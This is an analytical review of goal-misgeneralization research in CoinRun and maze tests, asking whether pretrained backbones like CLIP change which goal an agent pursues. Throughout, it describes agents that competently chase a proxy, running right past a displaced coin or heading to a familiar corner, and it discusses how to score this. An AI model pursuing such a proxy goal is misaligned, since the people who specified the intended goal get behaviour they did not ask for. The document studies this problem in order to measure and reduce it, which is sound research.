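# Do pretrained visual and language backbones change which goal an agent learns? Results from CoinRun and maze tests

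## The tests, and what a pretrained backbone replaces

CoinRun is a simple platform video game that Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) to measure how well a trained agent handles levels it has not seen before. The agent is a program that takes in the screen image and picks the next move. It controls a character that starts at the far left of the level, with a single coin at the far right and fixed and moving obstacles in between. Touching an obstacle kills the character, and the coin is the only source of reward. A level ends when the character dies, takes the coin or uses up 1,000 time steps.

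Three years later, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents with the coin in its usual place at the right-hand end of the level, then tested them in levels where it lay at a random reachable spot. The agents still got past the obstacles and enemies, but they generally ignored the coin and carried on to the right-hand end.

Those agents learned everything, including how to make sense of an image, from playing CoinRun. Many other agents start from a pretrained backbone, which is a network, or part of one, that has learned from photographs, captions or text before the agent's own task begins. An agent that already knows something about what a coin looks like might be more likely to go for the coin. Far fewer experiments address this than the broader question of whether pretraining makes agents better.

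### Two goals that earn the same reward

The *intended goal* is what the agent is rewarded for in training, in this case collecting the coin. A *proxy goal* is a different goal that earns the same reward in training, such as running to the right-hand end. *Goal misgeneralization* occurs when an agent trained with a correct reward competently pursues a proxy goal in a new setting. If the agent instead dies, gets stuck or wanders about, its behaviour shows no goal, which is called *capability failure*.

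Langosco and colleagues define the distinction formally. For a trajectory τ, the record of what the agent did in one episode, they compare its probability under a mixture of policies that each pursue some reward function, p_agt(τ), with its probability under a mixture of arbitrary fixed rules for moving, p_dev(τ). Goal misgeneralization occurs when the agent's reward in the new setting is low but p_agt(τ) is on average larger than p_dev(τ). They checked this on scripted paths in a small grid world. The probability of being goal-directed was 0.9999 for paths that led reliably to the goal's old location and 0.07 for paths that mostly wandered. They note that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so for CoinRun they count outcomes instead.

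*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) adds the condition that the model must be capable of the intended goal in the new setting, meaning that a little further tuning would get it there. This matters for the displaced coin because an agent that could not reach a coin halfway up a level would fail for lack of ability, whatever goal it had learned. The paper's definition also covers systems that learn without any reward. It uses "goal" to describe behaviour, so the model need not contain an inner representation of one.

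The relevant environments from Langosco and colleagues are CoinRun and two adaptations of a maze game from Procgen. Procgen is a suite of games in which a program generates new levels, so an agent cannot rely on memorized routes. The agent never encounters the test version of any of the three environments during training.

| Environment | In training | In the test | Intended goal | Proxy goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
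| CoinRun | Coin always at the right-hand end, next to a wall | Coin at a random reachable spot | Collect the coin | Run to the right-hand end |
| Maze I | Cheese always in the top right corner | Cheese at a random spot | Reach the cheese | Reach the top right corner |
| Maze II | A yellow diagonal line at a random spot | A yellow gem and a red diagonal line, each at a random spot | Reach the line | Reach the yellow object |

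CoinRun and Maze I test whether an agent pursues an object or a place. Maze II tests whether it pursues a shape or a colour, and position favours neither. In Maze II the agent was rewarded for a yellow line in training, but the test contains no yellow line, so the reward alone does not determine which object is the right one. Langosco and colleagues call the choice of the gem misgeneralization *if* the designer meant lines. *Guide Your Agent with Adaptive Multimodal Rewards* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2023) reused all three environments and removed this ambiguity by giving the agent a written instruction to collect the line.

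*CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, shows why training cannot separate the goals by writing them as reward functions. The true reward R is 1 when the agent first gets the coin and 0 otherwise. The proxy reward R′ is 1 when the agent first reaches the right-hand end of the level. Because the coin is always at that end during training, the agent receives R and R′ together on every training level. Any policy therefore has the same expected reward under both, and any change to the network that raises one raises the other equally. More levels of the same kind do not help. Langosco and colleagues trained on 100,000 of them for 200 million time steps, and none provided evidence against running right.

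When the reward doesn't distinguish the intended goal from a proxy, which one the agent learns depends on its *inductive bias*, meaning whatever in the network's architecture, starting weights and training procedure makes some solutions easier to reach than others. Langosco and colleagues expect the agent to learn the proxy when it rests on simpler features than the intended goal or gives more frequent feedback. Shah and colleagues add that chance also plays a part, since two networks that fit the training data equally well can behave differently in a new setting because of their random initial weights.

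A pretrained backbone could matter here because it replaces the random starting weights, which help break the tie, with weights shaped by other data.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found evidence that earlier training can leave such a mark. They trained small image-processing agents in mazes to seek one coloured shape, then trained most of them to seek a second. When they later offered the agents pairs of objects, the reward did not determine which to choose, but a single score per object predicted the more frequent pick in about 90% of held-out pairs. Visually salient features drove the preferences, and goals from the first stage persisted through the second. However, the first stage also trained agents to seek rewards in the same mazes. Learning from captioned photographs is much less similar to the task, so its effect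 on the agent's goals could be much weaker.

### Encoder and policy

An agent that plays from images has an *encoder*, which turns the image into a vector of numbers, and a *policy*, which turns that vector into an action. In the agents of Langosco and colleagues, the encoder is a convolutional network, a standard design for images. Its output goes to two smaller networks, an actor that chooses the moves and a critic that estimates future reward. All three networks start from random weights and train together, so nothing makes the encoder represent a coin separately from the wall behind it.

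A pretrained encoder has learned its features before the agent starts training on the task. In *Pre-Trained Image Encoder for Generalizable Visual Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Xue and colleagues (2022) kept the weights of a pretrained image network fixed and trained only the layers after it. An encoder used this way is *frozen*. If training on the task continues to adjust the pretrained weights, the encoder is *fine-tuned*, and a training signal that cannot distinguish the two goals can also change the features.

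The policy can learn in two ways. In *reinforcement learning*, the agent acts, collects rewards and shifts towards actions that led to more of them. The aim is to find the policy that maximizes the expected value of Σ γᵗ rₜ, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, a number just below 1, makes later rewards count slightly less. Langosco and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm.

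In *behaviour cloning* there is no reward. The agent learns from recordings of an expert to predict the expert's action from what was on the screen, much as a classifier learns labels. Kim and colleagues used this method, first training expert agents by reinforcement learning and then recording 500 of their runs through CoinRun and 1,000 through the mazes. The goal is still ambiguous, because a recording of an agent collecting a coin at the right-hand end also shows an agent running to the right-hand end. The experts learned on the training levels too, so they may have been aiming for the right-hand end rather than the coin, and the recordings would look the same in either case.

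### What the backbones learned from

Four kinds of pretraining appear in this literature. The oldest uses ImageNet, a collection of photographs that people have sorted into fixed categories. A typical ImageNet encoder is trained to classify 1.28 million of these images.

CLIP learns from captions instead. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) gathered 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet and trained two encoders together, one for images and one for text. At each training step, the encoders turn the images and texts in a batch of N pairs into vectors. Training raises the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) of the N true pairs and lowers it for the N² − N false ones, which number over a billion in a batch of 32,768 pairs. Images and texts then share one space, where a picture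 of a coin should lie close to the words "a coin". The same should hold for objects that aren't in any fixed list of categories.

M3AE, the multimodal masked autoencoder, uses one encoder for both images and text. In *Multimodal Masked Autoencoders Learn Transferable Representations*, Geng, Liu and colleagues (2022) cut each image into patches, join the patches and the caption's words in a single sequence, hide 75% of each, and train the network to reconstruct what is missing. They drew their data from a set of about 12 million captioned images. Training with captions seems to add information about objects to the features. A linear classifier using frozen features identified ImageNet categories with 61.3% accuracy for M3AE, 44.6% for a version trained on the images alone, and 69.0% for a CLIP model.

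Language models learn from text only. BERT predicts hidden words in a sentence, and the GPT models predict the next word. Their training text contains a lot about coins, but they never receive an image of one. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2022) point out in *Instruction-Following Agents with Multimodal Transformer* that this makes it hard to connect words such as colour terms to what a camera shows, so the agent has to learn that link during its own task.

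### Where the pretrained model sits

Designs described as "an agent with a pretrained model" have little in common, and the pretrained model could affect the agent's goal differently in each.

The pretrained model may be the policy's encoder, as in Yuan and colleagues' work. It then changes what information reaches the policy and in what form, but it does not specify what the agent is supposed to do.

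A pretrained backbone may process a written instruction. Liu and colleagues built InstructRL, an agent in which M3AE encodes both the camera images and a command, and a policy trained by behaviour cloning picks the actions. This is a *text-conditioned policy*. In one of their simulated robot tasks, the agent must press coloured buttons in a given order, and it needs the command because nothing in the scene shows the order. In CoinRun, by contrast, Kim and colleagues gave their agents the sentence "The goal is to collect the coin" on every training level. The sentence names the intended goal correctly, but because it never changes, the policy can ignore it without being penalized in training.

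A pretrained backbone can also supply a reward signal, as Kim and colleagues propose. At each time step, they compute the CLIP similarity between the current image and the instruction and treat it as a reward, rₜ. The sum of these rewards from step t to the end of a recorded run is the return, Rₜ. A *return-conditioned policy* learns to predict the expert's action from the recent images and Rₜ. At test time, it starts from a target return, which then changes with the similarity measured at each step. The instruction is still constant, but the reward computed from it depends on what is on the screen, so it can still carry information about the coin after the coin has moved.

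Their main comparison on CoinRun and the mazes is between this agent and InstructRL, which both use the same pretrained M3AE model to encode the images. We can therefore learn about the reward signal from this comparison, but we can't use it to determine what a pretrained encoder does compared with one trained from scratch.

### Two opposed expectations

A pretrained encoder could plausibly favour the intended goal. A network that starts from random weights has to learn to recognise the coin as an object, and the training levels provide little pressure to do so because the end wall predicts reward just as well. A pretrained encoder may already separate objects from backgrounds. Yuan and colleagues hope that features learned from a wide range of real images can pick out the main components of a scene even when its appearance changes. If agents tend to learn the simpler of two equally predictive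 features, and pretraining has made the coin a simple feature, then they should learn to pursue the coin more often.

Pretraining makes other features easier to recognize along with the coin. An encoder that represents objects well is likely to represent their position and colour well too. M3AE attaches a two-dimensional position code to every image patch, so "top right" is available to a maze agent from the start. In Maze II, both candidate features, yellow and diagonal, are the sort of thing a model learns from captioned photographs. In CoinRun, the proxy "keep moving right and avoid obstacles" hardly depends on the encoder, since it requires good features of the obstacles but none of the coin. Making the coin easier to recognize therefore does not make the proxy harder to learn.

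Some details of the methods also weaken the case for optimism. Yuan and colleagues got their best results from the early layers of the ImageNet network, which tend to respond to edges, textures and colours more than to whole objects. Kim and colleagues warn that the images an agent receives can differ enough from those CLIP learned from to make the similarity score misleading. For example, a cartoon coin a few pixels across looks little like a photograph of a coin. I don't expect the argument from prior knowledge of objects to apply fully to these games, and it gives no prediction for Maze II, because knowing what yellow is and what a line is does not determine which of them the reward was for.

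## How agents trained from scratch behave, and how the tests are scored

To find out whether pretraining changes an agent's goal, we need to know how often an agent without pretraining collects a displaced coin, and how often it does so by accident. Accidents are very common. In CoinRun, a script that only moves right collects the coin in more than half of the test levels.

### The from-scratch agent in CoinRun

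Langosco and colleagues trained their CoinRun agent with PPO, giving it a reward of 10 for the coin and 0 for everything else. The network had no memory and chose each move from a single frame. Cobbe and colleagues designed ordinary CoinRun so that existing algorithms, given enough levels and training time, learn a nearly optimal policy for all of its levels. When a trained agent leaves the coin behind, a general lack of skill is therefore an unlikely explanation.

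Langosco and colleagues found that agents consistently ran past the displaced coin across several seeds. A *seed* is the number that fixes a training run's starting weights and other random choices.

An agent that runs to the right-hand end might have learned to keep moving right, or to go to the wall that always stood beside the coin. Langosco and colleagues tested which it had learned by making the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall in 114 episodes and kept going through it every time, so the policy had learned to move right, although the critic gave its highest values to positions beside the wall. To move right, the agent has to see obstacles, but it doesn't have to recognize anything as a destination.

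Shah and colleagues got the same result with a different agent, which typically ignored a coin placed in the middle of the level and went to the end. They used V-MPO, another reinforcement learning algorithm, and a network with a memory component. They also used almost 100 million levels, compared with 100,000 for Langosco and colleagues, and averaged their results over 10 seeds, with 1,000 test episodes for each. The proxy goal is therefore unlikely to be specific to PPO, networks without memory or a limited supply of levels.

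### Coins touched by accident

The character crosses a CoinRun level from left to right, so a coin at a random spot often lies on its route. The *coin-blind rate* is how often an agent that ignores the coin touches it by accident.

The 2023 paper *CoinRun* estimated this rate with a script. The researchers trained a standard agent in the same way as Langosco and colleagues and tested it on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It took the coin in 59.13% of them. They also ran a script that ignored the image and switched at random between moving right, jumping right and moving right while pressing down. The script took the coin in 55.50% of levels, so the agent's slightly higher rate is weak evidence that it pursued the coin.

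The difference is 3.63 percentage points. With 50,000 test levels, the sampling error is only a few tenths of a point, so the difference is probably real, but coin-seeking may not be the cause. The script runs into monsters and lava and gets stuck. A trained agent avoids more of these hazards, so it survives to touch more of the coins that happen to be in its path. In one level, the researchers saw the agent reach the right-hand wall and keep jumping against it, with the coin in plain view on the ground behind the agent.

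Skill alone could produce this difference, as an example with made-up numbers shows. Suppose that running right would take an agent through the coin's position in 65% of levels. An agent that survives as far as the coin 85% of the time would get it in 0.65 × 0.85 ≈ 55% of levels. An agent with the same goal that survives 91% of the time would get it in 59%.

The raw coin score is a seriously flawed way to compare the goals of pretrained and from-scratch agents. If pretrained features help an agent spot obstacles, its score will go up even if its goal has not changed.

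One way to correct for accidents is to rescale the score. If s is the agent's success rate and b is the coin-blind rate, then (s − b)/(1 − b) is 0 for an agent that only matches the coin-blind baseline and 1 for an agent that always takes the coin. The table shows the rescaled scores for the four results in *CoinRun*. Two of them come from ACE, a proprietary method from the company Aligned AI, where some of the researchers work. ACE uses images from the test levels, without any reward information, to form two hypotheses about what the reward was for. In the main version, a human chooses between them, while in the "prudent" version the agent pursues the average of the two.

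| Agent | Coin taken | Points above the script | Rescaled score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always-right script | 55.50% | 0 | 0 |
| Standard agent | 59.13% | 3.63 | 0.08 |
| Prudent ACE agent | 65.42% | 9.92 | 0.22 |
| ACE agent | 71.70% | 16.20 | 0.36 |

The ACE agent went back for the coin in the level where the standard agent kept jumping at the wall, but it missed more than a quarter of all coins. So in this study, an agent that ignores the coin and one that goes after it score only about 13 points apart. Comparing ACE with agents that never saw the test levels isn't fair, because ACE trained on them for 100,000 time steps. Its developers also have a commercial interest in the result. ACE is useful here mainly as a rough guide to how a coin-seeking agent scores.

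A script is a crude baseline because it lacks the trained agent's skill. A skilled agent that ignores the coin would probably touch it more often than the script does, so even a rescaled score of 0.08 may overstate how much the standard agent pursues the coin. Making the coin invisible is a better control because it compares the same trained agent with and without sight of the coin. Shah and colleagues found that their original agent earned nearly identical rewards in both cases, so it appears to have collected almost all of its coins by accident.

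Langosco and colleagues also used an invisible coin but got a slightly different result. Even when the coin had always been at the end in training, their agent misgeneralized less often than an agent that completely ignored the coin would have. Their agent may therefore have been weakly attracted to the coin. Deaths might also explain part of the difference, because an agent that dies before the end has neither taken the coin nor completed the proxy goal.

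The scores from these papers cannot be compared directly. *CoinRun* acknowledges that its figure for the standard agent is quite different from the one Langosco and colleagues reported, and a member of that team confirmed that they had used a different baseline.

### Moving the target during training

Researchers can also change which goal an agent learns by moving the target in some of the training levels, without modifying the encoder. The results provide a baseline for judging the effect of pretraining, because they show how much evidence an agent trained from scratch needs before it stops pursuing the proxy.

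Langosco and colleagues trained a series of CoinRun agents and varied the share of training levels in which the coin was placed at random. Random placement in just 2% of levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization, and larger shares reduced it further. With their usual 100,000 training levels, 2% is 2,000 levels, and running right would still reach the coin in some of them. The standard agent in *CoinRun* missed about 41% of randomly placed coins. At that rate, an agent that ignored the coin would miss it in roughly 820 of the 2,000 levels and lose less than 1% of the total reward.

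The large effect of such a small penalty suggests that a from-scratch network can learn to recognize the coin quite easily once recognition affects its reward. If so, the argument that pretraining helps by supplying knowledge of objects looks weaker, at least for CoinRun. The from-scratch agent's main problem seems to be that its training levels never penalize it for ignoring the coin, and a pretrained agent would train on the same levels.

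Shah and colleagues moved the coin a shorter distance in many more levels. They set its horizontal position in steps of 10% of the level's length. When they spread coins evenly over the rightmost 20%, the coin was 80%, 90% or 100% of the way along, so it was short of the end in about two thirds of the levels. Agents trained on these levels later collected coins anywhere in the level, including where no coin had appeared in training.

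In Maze I, Langosco and colleagues trained agents with the cheese at a random spot within a region around the top right corner, and varied the region's size from 1 to 16. Agents trained with larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere in the maze, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. The researchers found this somewhat surprising, because the corner no longer predicted the reward perfectly.

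The difference between the two games may come from how much reward an agent loses when the coin or cheese is moved slightly. A maze agent can head for the corner and look for the cheese once it gets close, so it loses little reward as long as the cheese is near the corner. In CoinRun, an agent that runs past the coin gets nothing unless it turns back. Neither paper tests this explanation.

### How rare can the informative levels be?

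In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) studied much smaller shares of informative levels. They call a level *distinguishing* if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is not optimal for the intended goal, and *non-distinguishing* otherwise. A maze with the cheese in the usual corner is non-distinguishing, and most mazes with the cheese elsewhere are distinguishing.

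Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training, and scale the rewards so that an agent can earn between 0 and 1 per level. An agent that pursues the proxy everywhere loses nothing on the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each of the others, so its average loss is at most α. In practice, training stops once the policy's average reward is within some tolerance ε of the best possible. If α ≤ ε, a policy that pursues only the proxy can meet that standard. The theorem shows that this outcome is possible, but it can't be used to predict which policy a network will learn because it doesn't include a model of inductive bias.

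For their experiments, Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three small grid games modelled on those of Langosco and colleagues:

- In Cheese in the Corner, the cheese is in the top left corner in non-distinguishing levels and can be anywhere in the others. It is a simplified version of Maze I.
- In Cheese on a Dish, the cheese and a dish share a square in non-distinguishing levels and usually occupy different squares in the others. The proxy goal is to reach the dish.
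- In Keys and Chests, the agent earns reward by opening chests and needs a key for each one. The proxy goal gives weight to collecting keys for their own sake. Keys are scarce in most training levels and plentiful in the test.

They trained agents with α at 0%, at values from 0.001% to 10%, and at 100%. Their ordinary training method, *domain randomization*, used PPO on fresh levels drawn from a fixed mixture. In Cheese in the Corner and in Keys and Chests, agents trained this way misgeneralized until about 10% of the training levels were distinguishing. In Cheese on a Dish, 1% was enough to prevent this. Langosco and colleagues reported a figure of 2% for CoinRun, which falls between these, but they did not test smaller shares. The threshold evidently differs between games.

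More training helped only a little. In Cheese on a Dish with α at 0.1%, ordinary training gradually stopped misgeneralizing after 200 million steps. When distinguishing levels were rarer, ordinary training did not do as well even after 1.5 billion steps as most of the paper's alternative methods did within 200 million.

These alternatives rely on *regret*, the gap between the return an agent gets and the best return possible in that level. An adversary finds high-regret levels and adds more of them to training, so mazes in which the agent ignores the cheese come up more often. In Cheese in the Corner, every version of this approach resisted misgeneralization at an α of 1%, where ordinary training failed. But in Keys and Chests, one version did worse than ordinary training because it estimated the best possible return poorly. Like placing coins randomly, this approach changes the training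 levels without changing the encoder.

The grid games also provide evidence about encoders. Their agents receive a stack of grids, or channels, of ones and zeros instead of a picture, and one channel shows only the position of the cheese. An encoder could hardly separate the cheese from its surroundings more cleanly, yet the agents still learned to go to the corner when distinguishing levels were rare. A clear representation of the intended target is therefore not enough to make an agent pursue it. But the rest of the network started from random weights, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit from pretraining more of the agent.

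In Cheese on a Dish, the way the input represented each object affected which one the agents pursued. In the main experiments, Abdel Sadek and colleagues deliberately favoured the proxy by repeating the dish's position in six channels and giving the cheese's position in only one. When they cut the dish to a single channel, ordinary training became fairly robust even with few distinguishing levels. Adding dish channels made misgeneralization much more likely. The reward and maze layouts stayed the same, so the change in behaviour came from the input format alone.

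This is probably the best evidence from agents without pretraining that an encoder could matter. A pretrained encoder also makes some features more prominent than others, but nobody chooses those features with the coin in mind, and the encoder could just as easily favour the proxy.

### Scoring both goals

An agent may score low on the intended goal because it pursued the proxy or because it got lost. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore scored the same trained agents on three measures: the return for the intended goal in distinguishing levels, the return for the proxy goal in those levels, and, as a check on competence, the return for the intended goal in non-distinguishing levels. They did not train the agents on the proxy reward.

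In the two cheese games, all the agents did well in non-distinguishing levels. In distinguishing levels, when they did badly on the intended goal, they tended to have a high proxy return. This combination is good evidence of goal misgeneralization, because a broken agent would do badly on both goals. Keys and Chests was harder to score because its proxy goal has no obvious reward function, so the researchers used the average number of keys the agent was carrying as a substitute.

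The meaning of a proxy score also depends on when the episode ends. In Cheese on a Dish, touching either object ends the episode, so the agent can reach only one. In Cheese in the Corner, an agent can visit the corner and then go on to the cheese, so it can score on both. CoinRun is similar, because touching the coin ends the level but reaching the right-hand end does not. An agent that is only running right may still hit a coin by accident halfway along, which raises its intended score and ends the level before it can earn any proxy return.

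An average over target positions can also hide a pattern. For Cheese in the Corner, Abdel Sadek and colleagues made 122 versions of a maze with the same walls and starting point but the cheese in a different square each time, and mapped the agent's return for each position. Agents trained with more distinguishing levels generally succeeded over a larger part of the maze, though some blind spots remained. A map like this can help show whether an agent was pursuing the cheese or reached it by accident. If the agent is only heading for the corner, its successes should be near the corner or on the way there. Each map came from a single training run, so the exact location of the blind spots may not mean much.

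Walls cut off the cheese in about 7% of the mazes from the distinguishing level generator, so no agent could score 100%. The researchers used the agents trained only on distinguishing levels as a guide to the highest return to expect.

### What a good score reports

A good way to score CoinRun is to sort the test episodes into three outcomes: the agent takes the coin, reaches the end without it, or dies or gets stuck before doing either. If all three rates come from the same test levels, they add up to 100%, and a reader can tell a change of goal from a change in skill.

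Langosco and colleagues reported capability failure and goal misgeneralization separately, which is much better than reporting only a coin rate. However, they measured capability failure in the training environments, where the coin is typically at the end, and goal misgeneralization in the test environments. Subtracting both rates from 100% therefore doesn't give the rate at which the agent took a displaced coin.

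When an episode runs out of time, the experimenter needs to record what the agent was doing as well as whether it got the coin. An agent that jumps against the end wall until step 1,000 has achieved the proxy goal, whereas one that spends the same time stuck behind a crate near the start has shown a capability failure.

Each agent also needs its own coin-blind rate, ideally measured with an invisible coin. Suppose an agent trained from scratch collects 59% of visible coins and 58% of invisible ones, while a pretrained agent collects 66% and 65%. The pretrained agent scores seven points higher in both tests, but seeing the coin adds only one point for either agent. Comparing both agents with one shared script would have made it look as if the pretrained agent had learned a better goal.

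Finally, a useful score shows how much the results vary between seeds, because the random starting weights can lead an agent to learn either goal. An average success rate of 50% could come from ten agents that each take half the coins, or from five that take every coin and five that take none. These two cases support different conclusions about which goals the agents learned.

The existing studies give limited information on how much individual agents vary. *CoinRun* gives a single percentage for its standard agent, and Shah and colleagues report an average over 10 seeds. Abdel Sadek and colleagues add a standard error, but that measures uncertainty about the average. With eight seeds, the standard deviation between individual agents is √8, or about 2.8, times the standard error. With so few agents, publishing the three outcome rates and the coin-blind rate for every seed would be simplest.

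## Image-text models on the displaced coin and the moved cheese

In 2023, Kim and colleagues compared their reward-based agent with InstructRL in CoinRun and both mazes. InstructRL had a pretrained encoder and a written instruction that named the coin, but it often missed the coin after they moved it. Their agent did better in all three environments.

### An instruction that never changes

InstructRL, which Liu and colleagues designed for robot tasks, passes M3AE's output to a transformer network, which predicts the expert's move from the last four time steps. Kim and colleagues kept M3AE frozen and trained two small layers on top of it.

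In their conference slides, Kim and colleagues trace the problem to the unchanging instruction. Two papers on robot policies, *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) and *APT* (2026), derive a limit on what such an instruction can contribute. Let a be the expert's action, v the image and ℓ the instruction, and let H stand for entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Once the image is known, the information that the instruction adds about the action is

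I(a; ℓ | v) = H(a | v) − H(a | v, ℓ) ≤ H(ℓ | v).

Given the scene, the instruction cannot reduce uncertainty about the action by more than the uncertainty about the instruction itself. Both papers consider robot data in which the scene nearly determines the instruction, so H(ℓ | v) is small. CoinRun has only one instruction, so H(ℓ | v) is zero. A policy that ignores the text can therefore fit the demonstrations as well as one that uses it. *APT* adds that training tends towards the policy that ignores the text because it is simpler, but this is an argument about inductive bias and does not follow from the inequality.

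The words could still have an effect. An encoder that processes image patches and words together might make the patches showing a coin more prominent when the sentence contains "coin", and the policy might come to rely on them. Training would neither encourage nor discourage this. Kim and colleagues released code that can also run InstructRL without instructions, which would test this directly, but they do not report the result.

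Later robot policies also make little use of redundant instructions. A *vision-language-action model* is a robot policy built on a pretrained model of images and text. In *LangForce* (2026), such a model trained without instructions succeeded in 44.6% of attempts across 24 simulated tasks, compared with 47.8% for the version that received them. In *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), a robot instructed to pick up a bottle of salad dressing made almost the same movements when the instruction was replaced with a string of random letters. When the bottle was removed from the scene, the robot grasped at the empty spot where it usually stood. Like the CoinRun agent, this policy went to a familiar place even though its task was to get an object.

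### Turning the instruction into a reward

Kim and colleagues call their method ARP, for adaptive return-conditioned policy. With f_vis and f_txt as CLIP's image and text encoders, the reward for an image oₜ and an instruction x is

rₜ = cos(f_vis(oₜ), f_txt(x)).

They rendered the games at a higher resolution than usual, 256 by 256 pixels, to make better use of the pretrained models.

The return is the sum of the remaining rewards, without discounting:

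Rₜ = rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + r_T.

ARP still trains the policy by behaviour cloning, not by maximising this reward. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) used CLIP similarity in place of the environment's reward in reinforcement learning.

Future rewards in a test level aren't known in advance, so Kim and colleagues set the initial target return at the 90th percentile of returns in the demonstrations. By the definition of the return, the target after each step is Rₜ₊₁ = Rₜ − rₜ. The policy therefore receives a number that depends on how well the screen has matched the instruction so far.

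This number is a fairly imprecise signal. Suppose, for illustration, that CLIP gives a similarity of 0.20 to frames without a coin and 0.25 to frames with one. With 100 steps left, the return would be between 20 and 25, so it would mostly reflect how many steps remain. One extra frame with the coin in view would raise it by only 0.05. Kim and colleagues do not show how such a change would make the policy turn towards the coin.

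The policy can also ignore the return. To discourage this, Kim and colleagues train the transformer to predict the return as well as the action. They tested the effect of removing return prediction in CoinRun, using *expert-normalized scores*, which divide the agent's success rate by that of an expert trained in the same environment. Without return prediction, the test score was 56.32% with frozen CLIP and 56.28% with fine-tuned CLIP, so a better reward made almost no difference. With return prediction, the scores were 63.32% and 72.36%. All four versions scored around 90% in the training environment.

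A signal that changes at every step is therefore not enough on its own. The images provide most of what the policy needs to imitate the expert, so training does little to make it use the return. InstructRL has the same problem with its instruction.

Kim and colleagues also computed the reward from an irrelevant sentence about the venue of a machine learning conference. Scores dropped considerably in both the training and test environments, so the agents depend on what the sentence means. But because training scores dropped, the bad reward probably made the agents less competent in general, and the test provides little evidence about their goals.

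### Fine-tuning where the coin never moves

To make the reward more reliable on game images, Kim and colleagues adapted CLIP using the same expert demonstrations. Their "fine-tuned" CLIP keeps the original weights fixed and adds small trainable layers to the image and text encoders. The adapted vector is a weighted sum of the original vector and the new layers' output.

They trained the additions with two losses. The first, adapted from a method called value-implicit pre-training (VIP), is meant to make the similarity rise smoothly over a run. Its main term is the logarithm of the average of

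exp(rₜ + 1 − γ rₜ₊₁)

over pairs of consecutive frames. This term gets smaller when the later frame matches the instruction better than the earlier one. Ideally, the similarity then indicates how many steps remain before the agent reaches the target. The second loss trains an inverse dynamics model (IDM), which predicts the expert's action from two consecutive frames and the instruction. It is meant to make the features less sensitive to backgrounds and textures that have no bearing on the agent's moves.

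Neither loss requires the reward to depend on the coin. In the demonstrations, the character gets closer to the coin as it approaches the right-hand end. A similarity score that tracked progress to the right would satisfy the first loss, and the second depends mainly on how the character moves. The reward model's training is therefore ambiguous in the same way as the policy's.

Even so, fine-tuning raised the CoinRun test score from 63.32% to 72.36%, while the training score barely changed, from 89.58% to 90.28%. Kim and colleagues also tried each loss alone, and the test score was 67.34% with the inverse dynamics loss and 70.35% with the VIP loss. The VIP loss produced the larger gain even though it seems more likely to teach the proxy.

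The most plausible explanation is that CLIP's original features limited what the new layers could learn. If frozen CLIP already associates images of coins with the word "coin", strengthening that association may be the easiest way to raise the similarity. A reward model trained from scratch with the same losses reached only 62.48%, which fits this explanation.

Keeping CLIP's weights fixed may also have helped. *Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding* (2025) argues that training a whole robot policy to predict actions gradually distorts the links its backbone has learned between images and words. Kim and colleagues do not report results from training all of CLIP, so it is hard to say how much keeping the weights fixed mattered.

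Kim and colleagues plot the similarity over example runs, and it generally rises as the agent approaches the target, in both training and test levels. The fine-tuned version gives smoother and steeper curves. But in CoinRun, an agent heading for a displaced coin is usually also moving right, so a reward that tracked either one could produce a rising curve. A run in which the agent jumps over the coin and continues to the end would be more informative. After the agent passes the coin, the similarity should fall if the reward tracks the coin and keep rising if it tracks the right-hand end. They do not report this comparison, and the fine-tuned reward may well track a mixture of the two.

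### How much better the agents did

Kim and colleagues recorded the demonstrations from experts trained on 500 levels. To normalize the test scores, they trained separate experts in the test environments. They tested on 1,000 levels, including new layouts and backgrounds, and averaged over three training runs. The table gives the expert-normalized test scores that they published as numbers, with the standard deviation between runs.

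| Test | InstructRL | ARP, frozen CLIP | ARP, fine-tuned CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun, displaced coin | Chart only | 63.32% ± 2.01 | 72.36% ± 3.48 |
| CoinRun, blue gem | 63.99% ± 3.07 | 77.05% ± 2.09 | 79.06% ± 6.69 |
| Maze I, moved cheese | Chart only | Chart only | 36.13% ± 0.78 |
| Maze II, line or gem | Chart only | Chart only | 40.95% ± 2.97 |
| Maze III, two lines and a gem | 21.21% ± 1.52 | 33.33% ± 4.01 | 38.38% ± 3.15 |

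InstructRL's scores on the three main tests appear only as bars in a chart, and neither the paper's appendix nor the code page lists the numbers. Kim and colleagues describe ARP's advantage as significant in all three tests and report that InstructRL and ARP with frozen CLIP performed similarly in training. The difference in the tests is therefore unlikely to come from how well the agents learned the training levels.

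The size of the CoinRun gain depends on how many coins the agents would have touched by accident. An agent's raw success rate cannot be higher than its expert-normalized score, so the fine-tuned agent took the coin in at most 72.36% of levels. The raw rate is probably very close to this, because the scores fit an expert success rate of 99.5% (63/0.995 = 63.32 and 72/0.995 = 72.36), though Kim and colleagues do not report that rate. For comparison, the always-right script in the 2023 paper *CoinRun* took 55.50% of coins, although its levels and time limit may have differed.

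The agents trained without return prediction are probably a better baseline. They had the same architecture and did equally well in training, but hardly responded to the quality of the reward. They scored about 56%, close to the script's score. ARP scored about 7 points higher with frozen CLIP and 16 points higher with fine-tuned CLIP. Many of the coins that ARP's agents collected may have just been in their path, and even the best agent missed more than a quarter of the coins.

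The advantage of fine-tuned over frozen CLIP appears to be real. The nine-point difference is about four times its standard error, although three runs per agent allow only a rough estimate. The advantage also stayed between 9 and 12 points when Kim and colleagues tried four weights on return prediction, from 0.001 to 1. At two of these weights, however, the frozen agent's results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of about 10 points.

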